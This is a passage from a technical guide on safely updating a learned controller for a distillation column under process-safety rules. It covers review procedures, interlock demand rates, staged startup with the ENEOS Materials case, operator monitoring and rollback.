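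Even if the plant holds a review every time, the reviewers may stop checking carefully. After several clean reviews, they expect the next to be clean too and fill in the form out of habit. The plant can discourage this by asking for measurements instead of ticks. The reviewers record the output of the limit logic and how far the reflux valve moved at the switch. They also answer a question whose answer changes each time: "What is the largest difference in this update, and what would an operator see?" Answers copied from the last form would then be wrong, and a manager could spot them.

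The leader can also plant a mistake on the test system now and then, such as a reflux limit of 85%, to see whether the reviewers find it. The leader has to remove the mistake afterwards and should never plant one on the live column. With only four updates a year, it would take a long time to learn much about any pair of reviewers, so a company with several learned controllers should combine the results across them.

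A run of clean reviews is not a good reason to drop the form. Suppose eight reviews in a row find no faults over two years. Even if the reviewers missed nothing and the updates were all similar, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fault in an update is still about 31%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Small changes that each qualify for the short form can add up to a large one. Every fourth update should therefore get the full review regardless of size, including a comparison with the last fully reviewed version.

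## Deciding whether to start when some behaviour remains unknown

A named manager had to accept version 14's 259 unexplained states before the team could close the action on them. It is not obvious how anyone could justify accepting them, because the PSM standard requires the plant to train operators in the change before startup, and nobody can fully describe the change.

An unexplained response that did no harm in simulation is usually a smaller worry than a situation nobody has tested. The engineers can't explain why version 14 makes different moves in those 259 states, but they ran the simulated column forward from each one and recorded the peak pressure. They have not tested two faults at once or checked the simulator against a real loss of cooling water.

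There are four main views on whether a plant may start while some of the controller's behaviour is unknown. One is that operators need training only in what affects their task. A stricter view is that reviewers cannot call the procedures adequate while the controller's behaviour during upsets is unknown. A third is that hard limits and interlocks should be used to contain the unknown behaviour, and a fourth is that only interpretable controllers should be allowed where an accident would be severe.

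### Training only in what affects the operator's task

OSHA comes close to the task-based view in advising that employees understand how a change affects their own tasks. The FAA grades pilot training in much the same way. Board operators already supervise model predictive controllers, though few of them could derive the calculation.

The comparison with predictive control is imperfect because a predictive controller's actions are easier to explain. An operator puzzled by one can phone an engineer, who can usually work out from its objective and constraints why it moved a valve. With version 14, the engineer may be as puzzled as the operator. The operator's task also includes taking over when the controller performs badly, so the unknown behaviour affects that task, although nobody can say how.

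The task-based view still works for instructions that stay valid whatever the controller does. For example, "Take over if pressure reaches 9 bar" depends only on the pressure, and the plant can train operators in it completely. But "Wait up to 90 seconds for the steam valve to close" depends on version 14 behaving on the real column as it did in the simulator. If the controller behaves differently, the pressure rule helps only if the operator has time to act before pressure rises from 9 bar to the interlock's limit of 10 bar.

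### Whether reviewers can call the procedures adequate

The PSSR has to confirm that the operating and emergency procedures are adequate. On the stricter view, reviewers can't confirm this for an upset unless they know how the controller will behave during it.

HSE gives this view some support. Its guidance says that control systems should keep the process stable in normal operation and in all expected upsets. HSE treats a learning system that directly controls a process as novel, so the plant has to assess the risks adequately. It also cites industry guidance that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". The response to a low cooling-water alarm on the example column does not meet any of these criteria, because the operator has to watch the steam valve for up to 90 seconds and then decide what to do. The industry guidance would apply if the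 plant relied on the alarm and operator together failing less than one time in ten.

Taken literally, the stricter view would stop most plants from starting anything, because no plant has tested every pair of faults on its conventional controls either. The PSM standard requires adequate procedures, not complete knowledge. But the stricter view is right about any step that depends on the learned controller acting in an untested way.

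The plant can often remove such steps. On the column, conventional logic could switch off the learned controller and cut the steam as soon as the cooling-water alarm sounds. Operators would then need to know what that logic does, and version 14's late steam cut would no longer matter. The plant would lose little, because the financial benefit of a controller like this comes from normal operation.

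*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes a similar arrangement on a factory heating network. Conventional rules take over when the temperature in a storage tank leaves a set range, and the learned controller resumes when the temperature returns to that range. Automatic resumption is reasonable for hot water, but on the column it could hand control back to version 14 in the same conditions that had just caused trouble, so a person should have to switch the learned controller back on.

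### Relying on hard limits and interlocks

If the hard limits and the interlock can contain the worst the controller might do, plant staff don't need to know exactly what it will do. The technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards allows this approach. It grades risk by the class of AI technology and the AI's possible influence on the safety function, according to KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and standards. An independent interlock is therefore only part of the assessment.

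The main difficulty is that an interlock sometimes fails. Each time it has to act is called a demand. In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King calculates the rate of hazardous events, $H$, by multiplying the number of demands a year, $D$, by the probability that the interlock fails on a demand, $P$.

Suppose the column's pressure reaches the interlock's limit 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the interlock fails once in 100 demands. An update then raises the demands to 0.4 a year:

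$$\begin{aligned}\text{before:}\quad H&=0.1\times 0.01=0.001\text{ a year}\\ \text{after:}\quad H&=0.4\times 0.01=0.004\text{ a year}\end{aligned}$$

The expected time between hazardous events has fallen from 1,000 years to 250, although the safety equipment is unchanged. An inspector testing the interlock would find it as reliable as before.

Under HSE's guidance, the failure of an ordinary control system should not put more demands on the protection than the protection's designers anticipated. HSE treats such a failure as a possible start of an accident and does not count the control system as a layer of protection. It also does not let a plant claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, so the starting figure of 0.1 is already close to the lowest rate a plant could claim.

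HSE also wants the claimed rate supported by experience in a similar application, by reliability analysis or by industry data. If a new version is installed every quarter, each one starts with no operating experience and gains little in service. At 0.4 demands a year, there is a 90% chance that a quarter will pass without one. The engineers have to estimate the rate from simulated upsets instead. If the plant has five upsets a year, a rate of 0.1 demands a year means that 2% of upsets reach the interlock's limit, and a rate of 0.4 means that 8% do. The engineers also need to allow for upsets that the new version causes.

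The plant could compensate by making the interlock reliable enough to fail no more than once in 400 demands, which would bring the hazardous event rate back to 0.001. For a simple interlock whose faults stay hidden until someone tests it, the average failure probability is roughly half the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests. Testing every three months instead of every year would therefore be enough. This agrees with HSE's rule of thumb that the time between tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands.

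More testing helps only up to a point. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. At two demands a year, the drum's safety function needs between three and four tests a year to meet the target. At 20 demands a year it needs 36, which would probably wear out the equipment being tested.

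Multiplying the two numbers also becomes inaccurate when demands are frequent. King gives a fuller formula for a simple interlock:

$$H=\lambda\left(1-e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

$\lambda$ is how often the interlock develops a dangerous fault, and $T$ is the time between tests. If the column's interlock develops a fault 0.02 times a year and the plant tests it annually, 0.4 demands a year gives 0.0036 hazardous events a year, close to the 0.004 from simple multiplication. Five demands a year gives 0.018, but multiplication gives 0.05, which is impossible because hazardous events can't outnumber the interlock's faults. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) also shows that the average failure probability itself depends on the demand rate.

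The lower figure does not justify accepting frequent demands. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 puts an interlock in a different category if it faces more than one demand a year. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that an interlock in that category, at the second of the standard's four reliability levels, must keep working when one component fails, a requirement that does not apply at lower demand rates. A software update that raises the demand rate above one a year could therefore oblige a plant to install a second pressure transmitter.

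These calculations assume that the controller and the interlock fail independently. If they share a pressure transmitter, a false low reading can make the controller add steam and also prevent the interlock from acting. If this causes one demand in 20, the interlock's overall failure probability rises from 1% to about 6%, and at 0.4 demands a year the column would have a hazardous event about every 42 years. HSE asks plants to examine shared components, power supplies and maintenance arrangements for this reason. It also suggests comparing the interlock's reading with the control system's, which would reveal a drifting transmitter if each system has its own.

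### Harmful combinations of permitted moves

A hard limit on each valve does not rule out a harmful combination of valve positions. Suppose the steam valve can open to at most 85% and the reflux valve to at most 80%. If both open that far, so much vapour rises through the column that it holds up the liquid flowing down, which is called flooding. As a rough rule for this invented column, flooding starts when the two percentages add up to more than 150, and the existing limits allow 165.

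The plant could add a joint limit:

$$s\le 85,\qquad r\le 80,\qquad s+r\le 150$$

Here $s$ and $r$ are the steam and reflux valve positions. A simpler solution is to lower the steam limit to 70%, so that $s + r$ is only 150 even with both valves at their limits.

The opposite combination can be harmful too. With the steam valve at 25% and the reflux valve at 80%, light hydrocarbon runs down the column and leaves with the heavier product, perhaps into a tank not designed to hold it. The pressure stays normal or falls, so the pressure interlock does not act. The column needs a separate safeguard, such as conventional logic that stops the flow to the tank when the temperature at the bottom of the column is too low.

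A controller could also move both valves back and forth, always within their limits, at a pace that makes the pressure swing further each time. Limiting how fast each valve may move would reduce this risk.

The learned controller on the factory heating network took only permitted actions but still behaved in a way its designers had not expected. It kept switching a heat store between charging and discharging and never ran one of the two generators. No one was in danger. The paper attributes the behaviour mainly to missing forecasts and to how the engineers had weighted the controller's goals.

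Engineers can test the limits without knowing the controller's policy. They disconnect the controller from the simulated column, drive the valves to the worst positions and through the worst swings that the limits permit, and check whether the safeguards are enough. With no cooling water and the steam valve at 85%, the simulated pressure might rise from 9 to 10 bar in 40 seconds. With the valve at 70%, the same rise might take 50 seconds. If the slowest operator needs a minute to take over and cut the steam, the plant also has to lower the pressure at which operators take over.

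This test still depends on the simulator, but it covers the 259 unexplained states and any others that the limits allow. It is therefore better evidence about unknown behaviour than another hundred upsets with version 14 in control. (The section on starting in stages describes how ENEOS Materials used limits.)

### Allowing only interpretable controllers

An interpretable controller is one whose rule an engineer can read and follow. Brandner and Lucia argue for the benefits of interpretable control and come close to the view that hazardous processes should use only interpretable controllers, but they do not propose banning other kinds.

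In the simulated polymerisation reactor, controllers that filled in a readable recipe outperformed those that acted on the process directly, contrary to the usual objection that readable controllers perform worse. Of the 288 direct controllers trained, only 58 completed all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke process limits in less than 5% of states. The best direct controller was slower than a recipe tuned by hand. The controllers that filled in a readable recipe broke no process limits and finished a batch more than an hour faster on average than the hand-tuned recipe.

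This result came from one simulated reactor, where the direct controllers did unusually badly. Some plants run directly trained policies successfully, so the result doesn't show that readable controllers are always as good as directly trained ones. But it means a plant should try a readable controller before accepting one that nobody can explain.

Readable logic also does not guarantee safety, because someone still has to use it to check the controller against new upsets. Bayer found the error in its readable temperature-control logic only after the explosion.

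A ban on starting any controller whose behaviour is partly unknown would be too broad where independent safeguards can contain the worst moves the controller is permitted to make. The ban is sensible where they can't, for example where a reaction could run away faster than any interlock could stop it. The plant would then depend on the controller itself for safety, and it should not depend on behaviour that nobody can describe.

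Operators of the example column can be trained in the change if they know the differences the engineers found, their takeover rules work whatever the controller does, and the safeguards can contain the worst moves the controller is permitted to make. OSHA has neither confirmed nor rejected this interpretation of the PSM standard. If the safeguards cannot contain those moves, more training will not make up for it.

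### Approving a class of updates in advance

A plant that updates a controller every quarter may want to settle some of these questions once instead of at each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety, but under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, an approved device needs no supplemental application if the change is consistent with a plan the agency has already approved.

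FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, sets out how it will make and test each one, and assesses their risks separately and together. The current edition (2025) keeps these three parts.

The plan has to state in advance what counts as passing. If the manufacturer can't resolve an update's failure, it records the result and does not release the update. Tests compare each new version with both the original and the previous one to catch gradual drift.

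FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. In one, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real cases. The retrained version predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer this apparent improvement because the plan did not cover it.

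In another example, software recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Because this changes the test, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation in this case too.

FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning, that it has an approved plan for changes, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how well the device now performs, what data the manufacturer used, and how users will hear about changes. The plan should also cover user training where appropriate.

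A plant could adopt much of this. For the example column, a plan might cover quarterly retraining on new plant data with the same inputs, outputs and hard limits. An update would qualify only if it passed these tests, fixed before retraining began:

- no simulated upset reaches the interlock's limit unless it did so with the old version
- peak pressure in each upset is no more than 0.2 bar higher than with either the last version or the original
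- the controller moves the same valve first in every type of upset
- unexplained differences make up less than 0.5% of the month's states

Some test upsets should be ones the people retraining the controller have never seen. FDA similarly wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, and to explain how they will prevent bias if they use the same data repeatedly.

Version 14 would fail this plan both because it raises reflux first when cooling water fails and because its 259 unexplained states make up 0.6% of the month. It would therefore go through the full procedure, while a routine retraining could use an assessment that the plant had already mostly prepared.

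The PSM standard has no exemption like the one in the device law, so the usual duties still apply to each update, starting with management of change (MOC). A plan can supply the technical basis and the tests, but someone must still authorise the update.

The plant would also be approving its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. Someone from another site should at least review the plant's plan, and review it again whenever the plant wants to relax a test.

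The plant also has weaker evidence. A manufacturer can test retrained software on stored patient records because the software's output doesn't change them. A column responds to every move its controller makes, so most of the plant's evidence has to come from a simulator. The column's controller also moves the valves itself, whereas in the ventilator example a healthcare provider enters the recommended settings.

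The FDA advises against labelling that describes changes users don't yet have, because it could confuse them. A plant can't avoid this risk, because it has to train five crews on a version that is not yet running.

### Start, restrict or refuse

The table gives the conditions for each decision on the example column. The figure of 0.1 demands a year is the rate the interlock's designers assumed.

| Decision | Conditions | Who may decide |
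|---|---|---|
| Start in closed loop | The review team has signed. Estimated demands on the interlock are no more than 0.1 a year. The safeguards contain the worst permitted moves. No procedure depends on an untested response. | The area manager |
| Start with narrower limits | The update meets those conditions only with tighter limits. The engineers have repeated the simulated upsets with them, and operators know about them. | The area manager and the process safety engineer, jointly |
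| Stay in advisory mode | The evidence is too thin for closed loop, for instance because nobody has checked the simulator where it matters. Operators have time to judge each recommendation. | The area manager. The shift supervisor may also return the controller to this mode |
| Refuse | The safeguards cannot contain the worst permitted moves, the update fails a test that the plant set in advance, or no manager will accept the remaining unknowns in writing. | Any member of the review team, by declining to sign |

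One person can choose the more cautious option, but a less cautious one needs more people to agree. If a team member refuses to sign, the area manager can ask for new evidence but can't overrule the refusal. The control engineer who retrained the controller advises on the decision but doesn't make it. A board operator can switch the controller off at any time, whatever the managers have decided.

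Narrowing the limits is an update, so it needs MOC. It can also introduce new behaviour, since a controller trained to use 85% steam may behave unexpectedly when the valve stops at 70%. The safest limits lie just outside the range the controller used in its tests. Suppose version 14 never requested more than 68% steam in the month's replay or in any simulated upset. A limit of 70% would not change any response operators learned, and would block only moves that nobody has seen.

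On that assumption, version 14 fits the second row of the table. The lower steam limit prevents flooding, and the plant adds the safeguard on the column's bottom temperature. Conventional logic takes over when cooling water fails, so the emergency procedure no longer depends on the late steam cut. The plant has to teach all five crews this simpler response and repeat the affected checks before startup, even if it misses April 10. The manager can then accept the 259 unexplained states in writing, because the safeguards do not depend on an explanation.

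Advisory mode is less safe than it may appear. Operators who see good recommendations for weeks may start following them without checking. They also can't review valve moves that arrive every few seconds, so advisory mode suits recommendations that change slowly, such as a new setpoint every half hour.

Refusing an update still leaves the plant with unknown behaviour. Version 13 is also a neural network that nobody can fully describe, and it has probably been through only one or two upsets in its three months of service. If the managers conclude that the safeguards can't contain version 14's worst permitted moves, they must conclude the same about version 13, because both versions have the same limits. The column should then run on its PID loops until the plant has improved the safeguards.

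## Starting in stages and watching the first weeks

The example plant has decided to start version 14, and it can hand over control of the column in stages. A plant can move a learned controller from simulation to advisory mode, then to closed loop under restrictions, then to full use, and it can return to an earlier stage at any point.

### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal | Move on when | Go back when |
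|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Responses to upsets that nobody would create on a real column | The controller passes tests fixed before training | The simulator disagrees with plant data |
| Advisory mode | Wrong inputs, and requests that experienced operators find odd | Engineers can explain the requests that operators rejected | Operators keep rejecting the same kind of request |
| Limited closed loop | How the real column responds to the controller's own moves | Every crew has supervised it in the conditions where it changed | Pressure or valve positions leave the predicted range |
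| Full use | Rare upsets, seasons, slow fouling | (last stage) | Any of the signs at the end of this section appears |

Shadow running suits version 14 better than advisory mode, because version 14 replaces a controller that already runs in closed loop and moves valves too often for anyone to approve each move. In shadow running, version 14 reads live data on a separate computer and calculates its moves while version 13 controls the valves. The plant can do this during the five weeks of crew training, so it causes no delay. It would expose a dead input or a wrong unit, but it has the same weakness as one-step replay, because version 13 still determines which states the column reaches.

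The two versions behave almost alike when the feed is below 90% of its design rate, so limited closed-loop operation there would test the wiring but little of the update. As a precaution, the plant could still start below 90%, running version 14 for three day shifts with the control engineer in the room and the column on its PID loops at night. It could then raise the feed from 88% to 92% in planned steps, until each of the five crews has watched the reflux valve settle 5 to 12 points further open.

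On the broad reading of "startup", the training and the pre-startup safety review (PSSR) have to be complete before the first restricted hour in closed loop. A plant can't call this stage a trial and leave those duties until full use. (A controller that keeps learning in service has no single startup, so this sequence doesn't fit it.)

### The ENEOS Materials column

The fullest public account of a staged start comes from ENEOS Materials, whose Yokkaichi plant in Japan makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. One column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat topped up with steam. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or snow can cool the column suddenly. PID loops and predictive control had not coped with these changes, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global. The company deliberately chose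 a task that these methods had not solved.

The project, subsidised by the Japanese government, began in August 2020, when JSR owned the plant. The supplier, Yokogawa (2022), described the steps in its original release. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the controller learned in it by reinforcement learning. (According to the 2026 account in Control Global, they used plant data for the simulator.) They then ran the controller on past data to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data to see whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training the controller.

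For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would give about 17,500 chances to compare the controller's recommendations with an operator's judgement.

The controller moved the valves itself only after this. Fixed rules limited its moves, but the published accounts don't include the values of the limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

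The controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. A Yokogawa vice president wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the project needed at least 30 days under AI control to count as a success, and that the run ended for scheduled maintenance. The companies therefore don't appear to have timed the end of the run to make the results look good. The test resumed after the shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reported stable control through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller and has used it for more than four years.

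Both companies have a stake in the story, and no outsider has published a check of it. The releases from the time agree with the later accounts on the dates and the length of the run, but are less definite about intervention. The 2026 account describes 840 hours without a manual takeover, whereas Yokogawa wrote in 2022 that "basically, no human intervention was required".

The best-known figure, the 40% steam saving in Yokogawa's 2023 release, is also relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. Operators of a plant that already has a well-tuned automatic loop shouldn't expect a similar saving.

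In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant staff recalls getting several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. Even after six months of reviewing its advice, they were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The calls also affect how to interpret "no takeover", because operators wanted to take over several times and would probably have done so more often if they had felt free to act without asking. Operators on the example column don't need permission, and the plant should log when they considered taking over as well as when they did.

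### Whether ENEOS Materials retrained the controller

The companies' accounts conflict on whether the model changed after the shutdown. Yokogawa's 2023 release lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant made modifications during the shutdown. Chai's 2026 presentation for the supplier also reports no model change. But the staff interview page says a new version "with even higher stability" started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and that Yokogawa had modified it using data on how the first one behaved.

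Perhaps the old version would still have worked and the team chose to improve it anyway. If there was a new version, one controller ran for the 840 hours and another for most of the four years. The new version also can't have had its own six months of operator-entered advice, because at most ten weeks passed between the end of the run and the end of April, and the column was shut down for part of that time.

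None of these accounts describes what the companies told operators about the new version or whether they trained anyone on it. A plant with quarterly updates would most like to copy that part of the case.

At the time of the interview, staff were working on another model to hold the liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. If the new model failed, they planned to go straight back to the current one.

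### What 840 hours can show

By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover is compatible with a true rate as high as

$$\frac{3}{840\ \text{hours}}=\frac{1}{280\ \text{hours}}$$

That would be about 31 takeovers in a year of continuous running. The true rate may be far lower, but the run alone can't show it. The calculation also assumes that future hours will resemble these 840, which all fell in one winter.

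Four years is about 35,000 hours. If one unchanged version had run that long without a takeover, the bound would fall to one takeover in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. The company's claim is weaker, since it reports four years without "model-related problems", and there could have been takeovers with other causes.

Staging provides weaker evidence about interlock demands. The example column's interlock is designed on the assumption of no more than 0.1 demands a year. The plant would need to run for 30 years without a demand to support that rate with 95% confidence from operating experience alone. If a version stays in service for one quarter without a demand, that shows with the same confidence only that the rate is below 12 a year. Staging can therefore catch a controller that is badly wrong, but the case that demands will be rare still has to rest on the simulated upsets and the safeguards.

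An update also reduces how much of the earlier experience counts. Version 13's hours are still good evidence about what the update didn't change, such as the valves, the limit logic and the operators' ability to switch to the PID loops. They are fair evidence about version 14 in conditions where the two versions make the same moves, but they provide almost no evidence about version 14 above 90% feed. If the column spends 12 hours a month above 90% feed, version 13 ran there for 36 hours during its quarter in service, and version 14 starts with none.

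### A heating network where simulation and reality can be compared

Vendors rarely publish simulated and real results side by side. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports both for the factory heating network whose learned controller did better in simulation than on the real system. In this table, "conventional" means the network's rule-based controller.

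| Measure | Simulated, conventional | Simulated, learned | Real, conventional | Real, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average generator run (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

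The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by 4% on the real network. The simulator also predicted that it would switch the generators on and off far more often than the conventional controller, but on the real network the difference almost disappeared. Because the simulator was too optimistic about cost and too pessimistic about switching, a plant can't correct for its errors by subtracting a fixed percentage from the simulated benefit.

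The real test was short and the comparison rough, but the engineers found a temperature problem that had not appeared in the simulation. They could accept finding it this way because the site was a research factory with conventional rules as a fallback.

The engineers had an earlier warning when they calibrated the simulator against measurements and several parameters ended up at the edge of the allowed range. This usually means the model is missing something and the fitting procedure is adjusting other parameters to compensate, although faulty measurements can also cause it. A plant could treat this as a reason to hold a controller at the simulation stage.

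*Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides scenario data and results from experiments on the same network, so other engineers can check them. Nothing comparable exists for the commercial deployments described here.

### Results and announcements at other plants

Evonik has kept its system in advisory mode. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating states of their 1-butene separation and trained fast models on the results. The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications. That saving reflects the operators and the software together, and Evonik doesn't say how often operators follow the advice.

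The published benefits at Borouge's Ruwais complex are forecasts. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026) reported potential efficiency gains of up to 20% after a proof of concept in a live production environment. Honeywell's June release, carried by Hydrocarbon Processing, still describes the benefits as potential and refers to further work to demonstrate them. The only measurement in its full text is that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in several pilots. Without the number of false predictions and missed alarms, an operator can't tell how useful that warning is.

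Other plants have staged their controllers by equipment. Yokogawa (2025) says Aramco's Fadhili gas plant introduced its controllers in three phases, section by section, before they took over the core of the acid gas removal unit. At ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, which belongs to a different company from ENEOS Materials, a learned controller first ran a butadiene unit for two days with 12 valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). After more tests with nine valves, continuous operation began in January 2023, according to the same supplier's *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). This was more than a year after the successful two-day trial. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* now also lists a crude distillation unit in regular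 operation.

| Site | Stage | Reported result | Stated only as potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik, Marl and Antwerp | Advisory | About 6% less steam; over 8.8% less CO₂ | 9–18% savings |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Proof of concept | Predictions 5–10 minutes before alarms, in pilots | Up to 20% more efficient, 20% less downtime, 15% lower operating cost |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Closed loop, under evaluation in October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam; about 5% less power | None given |
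| ENEOS, Kawasaki | Closed loop, regular use | Better economy than manual operation, without figures | None given |

All of these figures come from the companies or their suppliers, and they measure efficiency. None of the four sites has published counts of takeovers, alarms or interlock demands, which a reviewer of a hazardous process would need.

### Where staging falls short

In advisory mode, operators filter the controller's moves, so a manager shouldn't take a smooth month as proof that the controller is ready. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, operators reject 60, and the column runs smoothly. That month doesn't show how the column would have responded to the 60 rejected moves or to whatever the controller would have done next. The engineers should run each rejected move forward in the simulator. If ten push the pressure past 9 bar, the column ran smoothly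 because the operators rejected those moves.

A very high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because operators may have stopped checking the advice. How long they take to accept it is a clue, since two seconds is too short to compare a recommendation with the state of a column.

Long advisory periods also don't fit frequent updates. If a controller is updated quarterly, a six-month trial would end with two newer versions waiting. Suppliers are also under pressure to deploy quickly. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, a co-inventor of the Yokogawa algorithm, said that the next task was streamlining the safety steps so that customers could deploy as quickly as possible.

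A reasonable compromise is to run the six-month trial once, when the plant installs its first learned controller, and to run each later update in limited closed loop for two weeks. Two weeks is enough only if the behaviour comparison has found the differences that matter. If the comparison shows a change too large or too strange to describe, the plant should treat the update as a new controller and give it the six-month trial.

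Operators' attention also fades over time. The Yokkaichi operators who had telephoned to ask about stopping the AI later felt comfortable leaving it alone, and staff put its reliability at "100%". Operators who understandably trust a controller after years of good performance can easily extend that trust to a new version with no track record. They may also be least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, quotes Kanokogi as saying that the controller works almost perfectly in stable conditions but that people are still very important when there are disturbances.

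### What to count in the first weeks

The DCS should do the counting because people's attention fades. The figures below are invented for the example column. The table's middle column shows version 13's record.

| What the DCS counts | Version 13 | Investigate version 14 if |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takeovers | 2 a week | 6 or more in a week |
| Column alarms | 30 a week | 45 or more in a week, or an alarm that is new to this column |
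| Pressure above 9 bar | Once in ten weeks | It happens at all |
| Interlock demands | None in three months | It happens at all |
| Reflux valve at its 80% limit | 10 minutes a week | Much longer than the simulator predicted |

The threshold for takeovers allows for random variation. If version 14 causes an average of two a week and they occur at random, fewer than 2% of weeks will have six or more. With a threshold of four, engineers would have to look for a fault about one week in seven, so often that they would soon stop looking.

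If there is even one interlock demand in the first two weeks, the plant should run on the PID loops until the engineers know the cause. At the expected rate of 0.1 demands a year, the chance of a demand in that period is about one in 260. It could still be bad luck, but it is more likely that the controller is causing more demands than expected. Demands are too rare to give early warning, so the DCS also counts pressures above 9 bar.

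If operators rarely take over from the controller, it may be working well, or nobody may be watching it. The supervisor can find out which by asking an operator once a shift what the controller is doing and why. Operators need to log a reason for every takeover, even if it is only "didn't like the look of it".

Version 14 opens the reflux valve further by design, so the valve will reach its 80% limit more often than it did under version 13. The engineers should therefore compare the time at limits with the simulator's forecast instead of with version 13. If the simulator predicted an hour a week at the limit and the valve spends ten, the simulator is wrong about something, and the engineers should put less trust in its predictions for upsets.

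The engineers can also reverse the shadow run, so that version 14 controls the valves while version 13 calculates its moves on the separate computer. The earlier replay covered only states that version 13 had produced, so comparing the two versions in states that version 14 produces can reveal differences that nobody could see before startup.

With five upsets a year, the column has only about a one-in-three chance of an upset in the first four weeks. The extra staffing can end after a month, but the counting should continue for as long as the version is in service. Whenever the first real upset comes, the engineers should compare it with the simulated one, minute by minute, and tell all five crews what they found.

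### Shift handover

An operator who returns after four days off may find a different version running, or the same version at a different stage. At Bayer, the night crew did not mention at the shift change that they had started feeding the residue treater. A handover note for the column could be this short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Version 14, limited closed loop, steam limit 70% |
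| Time on PID loops | 02:10 to 02:50 |
| Reason | Reflux valve at 79% with feed at only 84%. Field operator found no equipment fault |
| Bypasses | None |
| Watch for | The same thing if feed drops quickly. Control engineer is checking the data |

The two operators should go through it at the console, where the incoming one can see the valve positions. During the first two weeks, the incoming operator also says aloud when they would take over from the controller. This takes a minute and will show whether they are still thinking of version 13.

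The note should record unusual behavior even if it stopped on its own. Five crews might each see the reflux valve behave oddly once and decide it wasn't worth mentioning, although their combined notes would have shown a pattern within a week.

### Going back to a version operators know

Rollback has two steps. First, the operator switches to the PID loops immediately, without asking permission. Later, when the column is steady, plant staff may decide to reload version 13. This second step is harder than it sounds because the plant has changed since version 13 was last in use.

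Version 13 was built for a steam limit of 85%, and the limit is now 70%. The engineers have to run version 13 through the simulated upsets with the new limit before version 14 starts. Otherwise the plant has no tested version to return to and should plan to stay on the PID loops. An added sensor or a software patch can also leave the earlier version untested for current conditions.

Reloading the old version is also an update, so it needs management of change (MOC). The plant can get the rollback approved in advance, in the same MOC file as version 14. The approval should name the exact file to reload and the people who may order the rollback.

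Operators know version 13, but that knowledge fades as they work with version 14. After two weeks with version 14, a reminder of the differences is probably enough. After three months, the crews will have adapted to the new version, and going back could surprise them as much as an update would. Anyone who joined in the meantime will never have trained on version 13, and the login check described earlier will catch them only if someone switches its list back to version 13.

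### When to reopen the review or the training

If an operator was surprised even though the controller did what the engineers' record describes, the training has failed. If the record doesn't describe what the controller did, the engineers have to correct it before retraining anyone, since more training on a wrong description would make matters worse.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Operators on two or more crews take over when the controller is behaving as described | Rewrite the briefing and retrain all five crews |
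| An operator waits past the takeover pressure of 9 bar | Repeat the simulator exercise with that operator. Check whether others would have waited too |
| The reverse shadow run finds a new kind of difference | Repeat the behaviour comparison, then grade the difference for training |
| A real upset develops faster than the simulated one | PID loops. Correct the simulator and the written evaluation of that upset, then hold a new PSSR |
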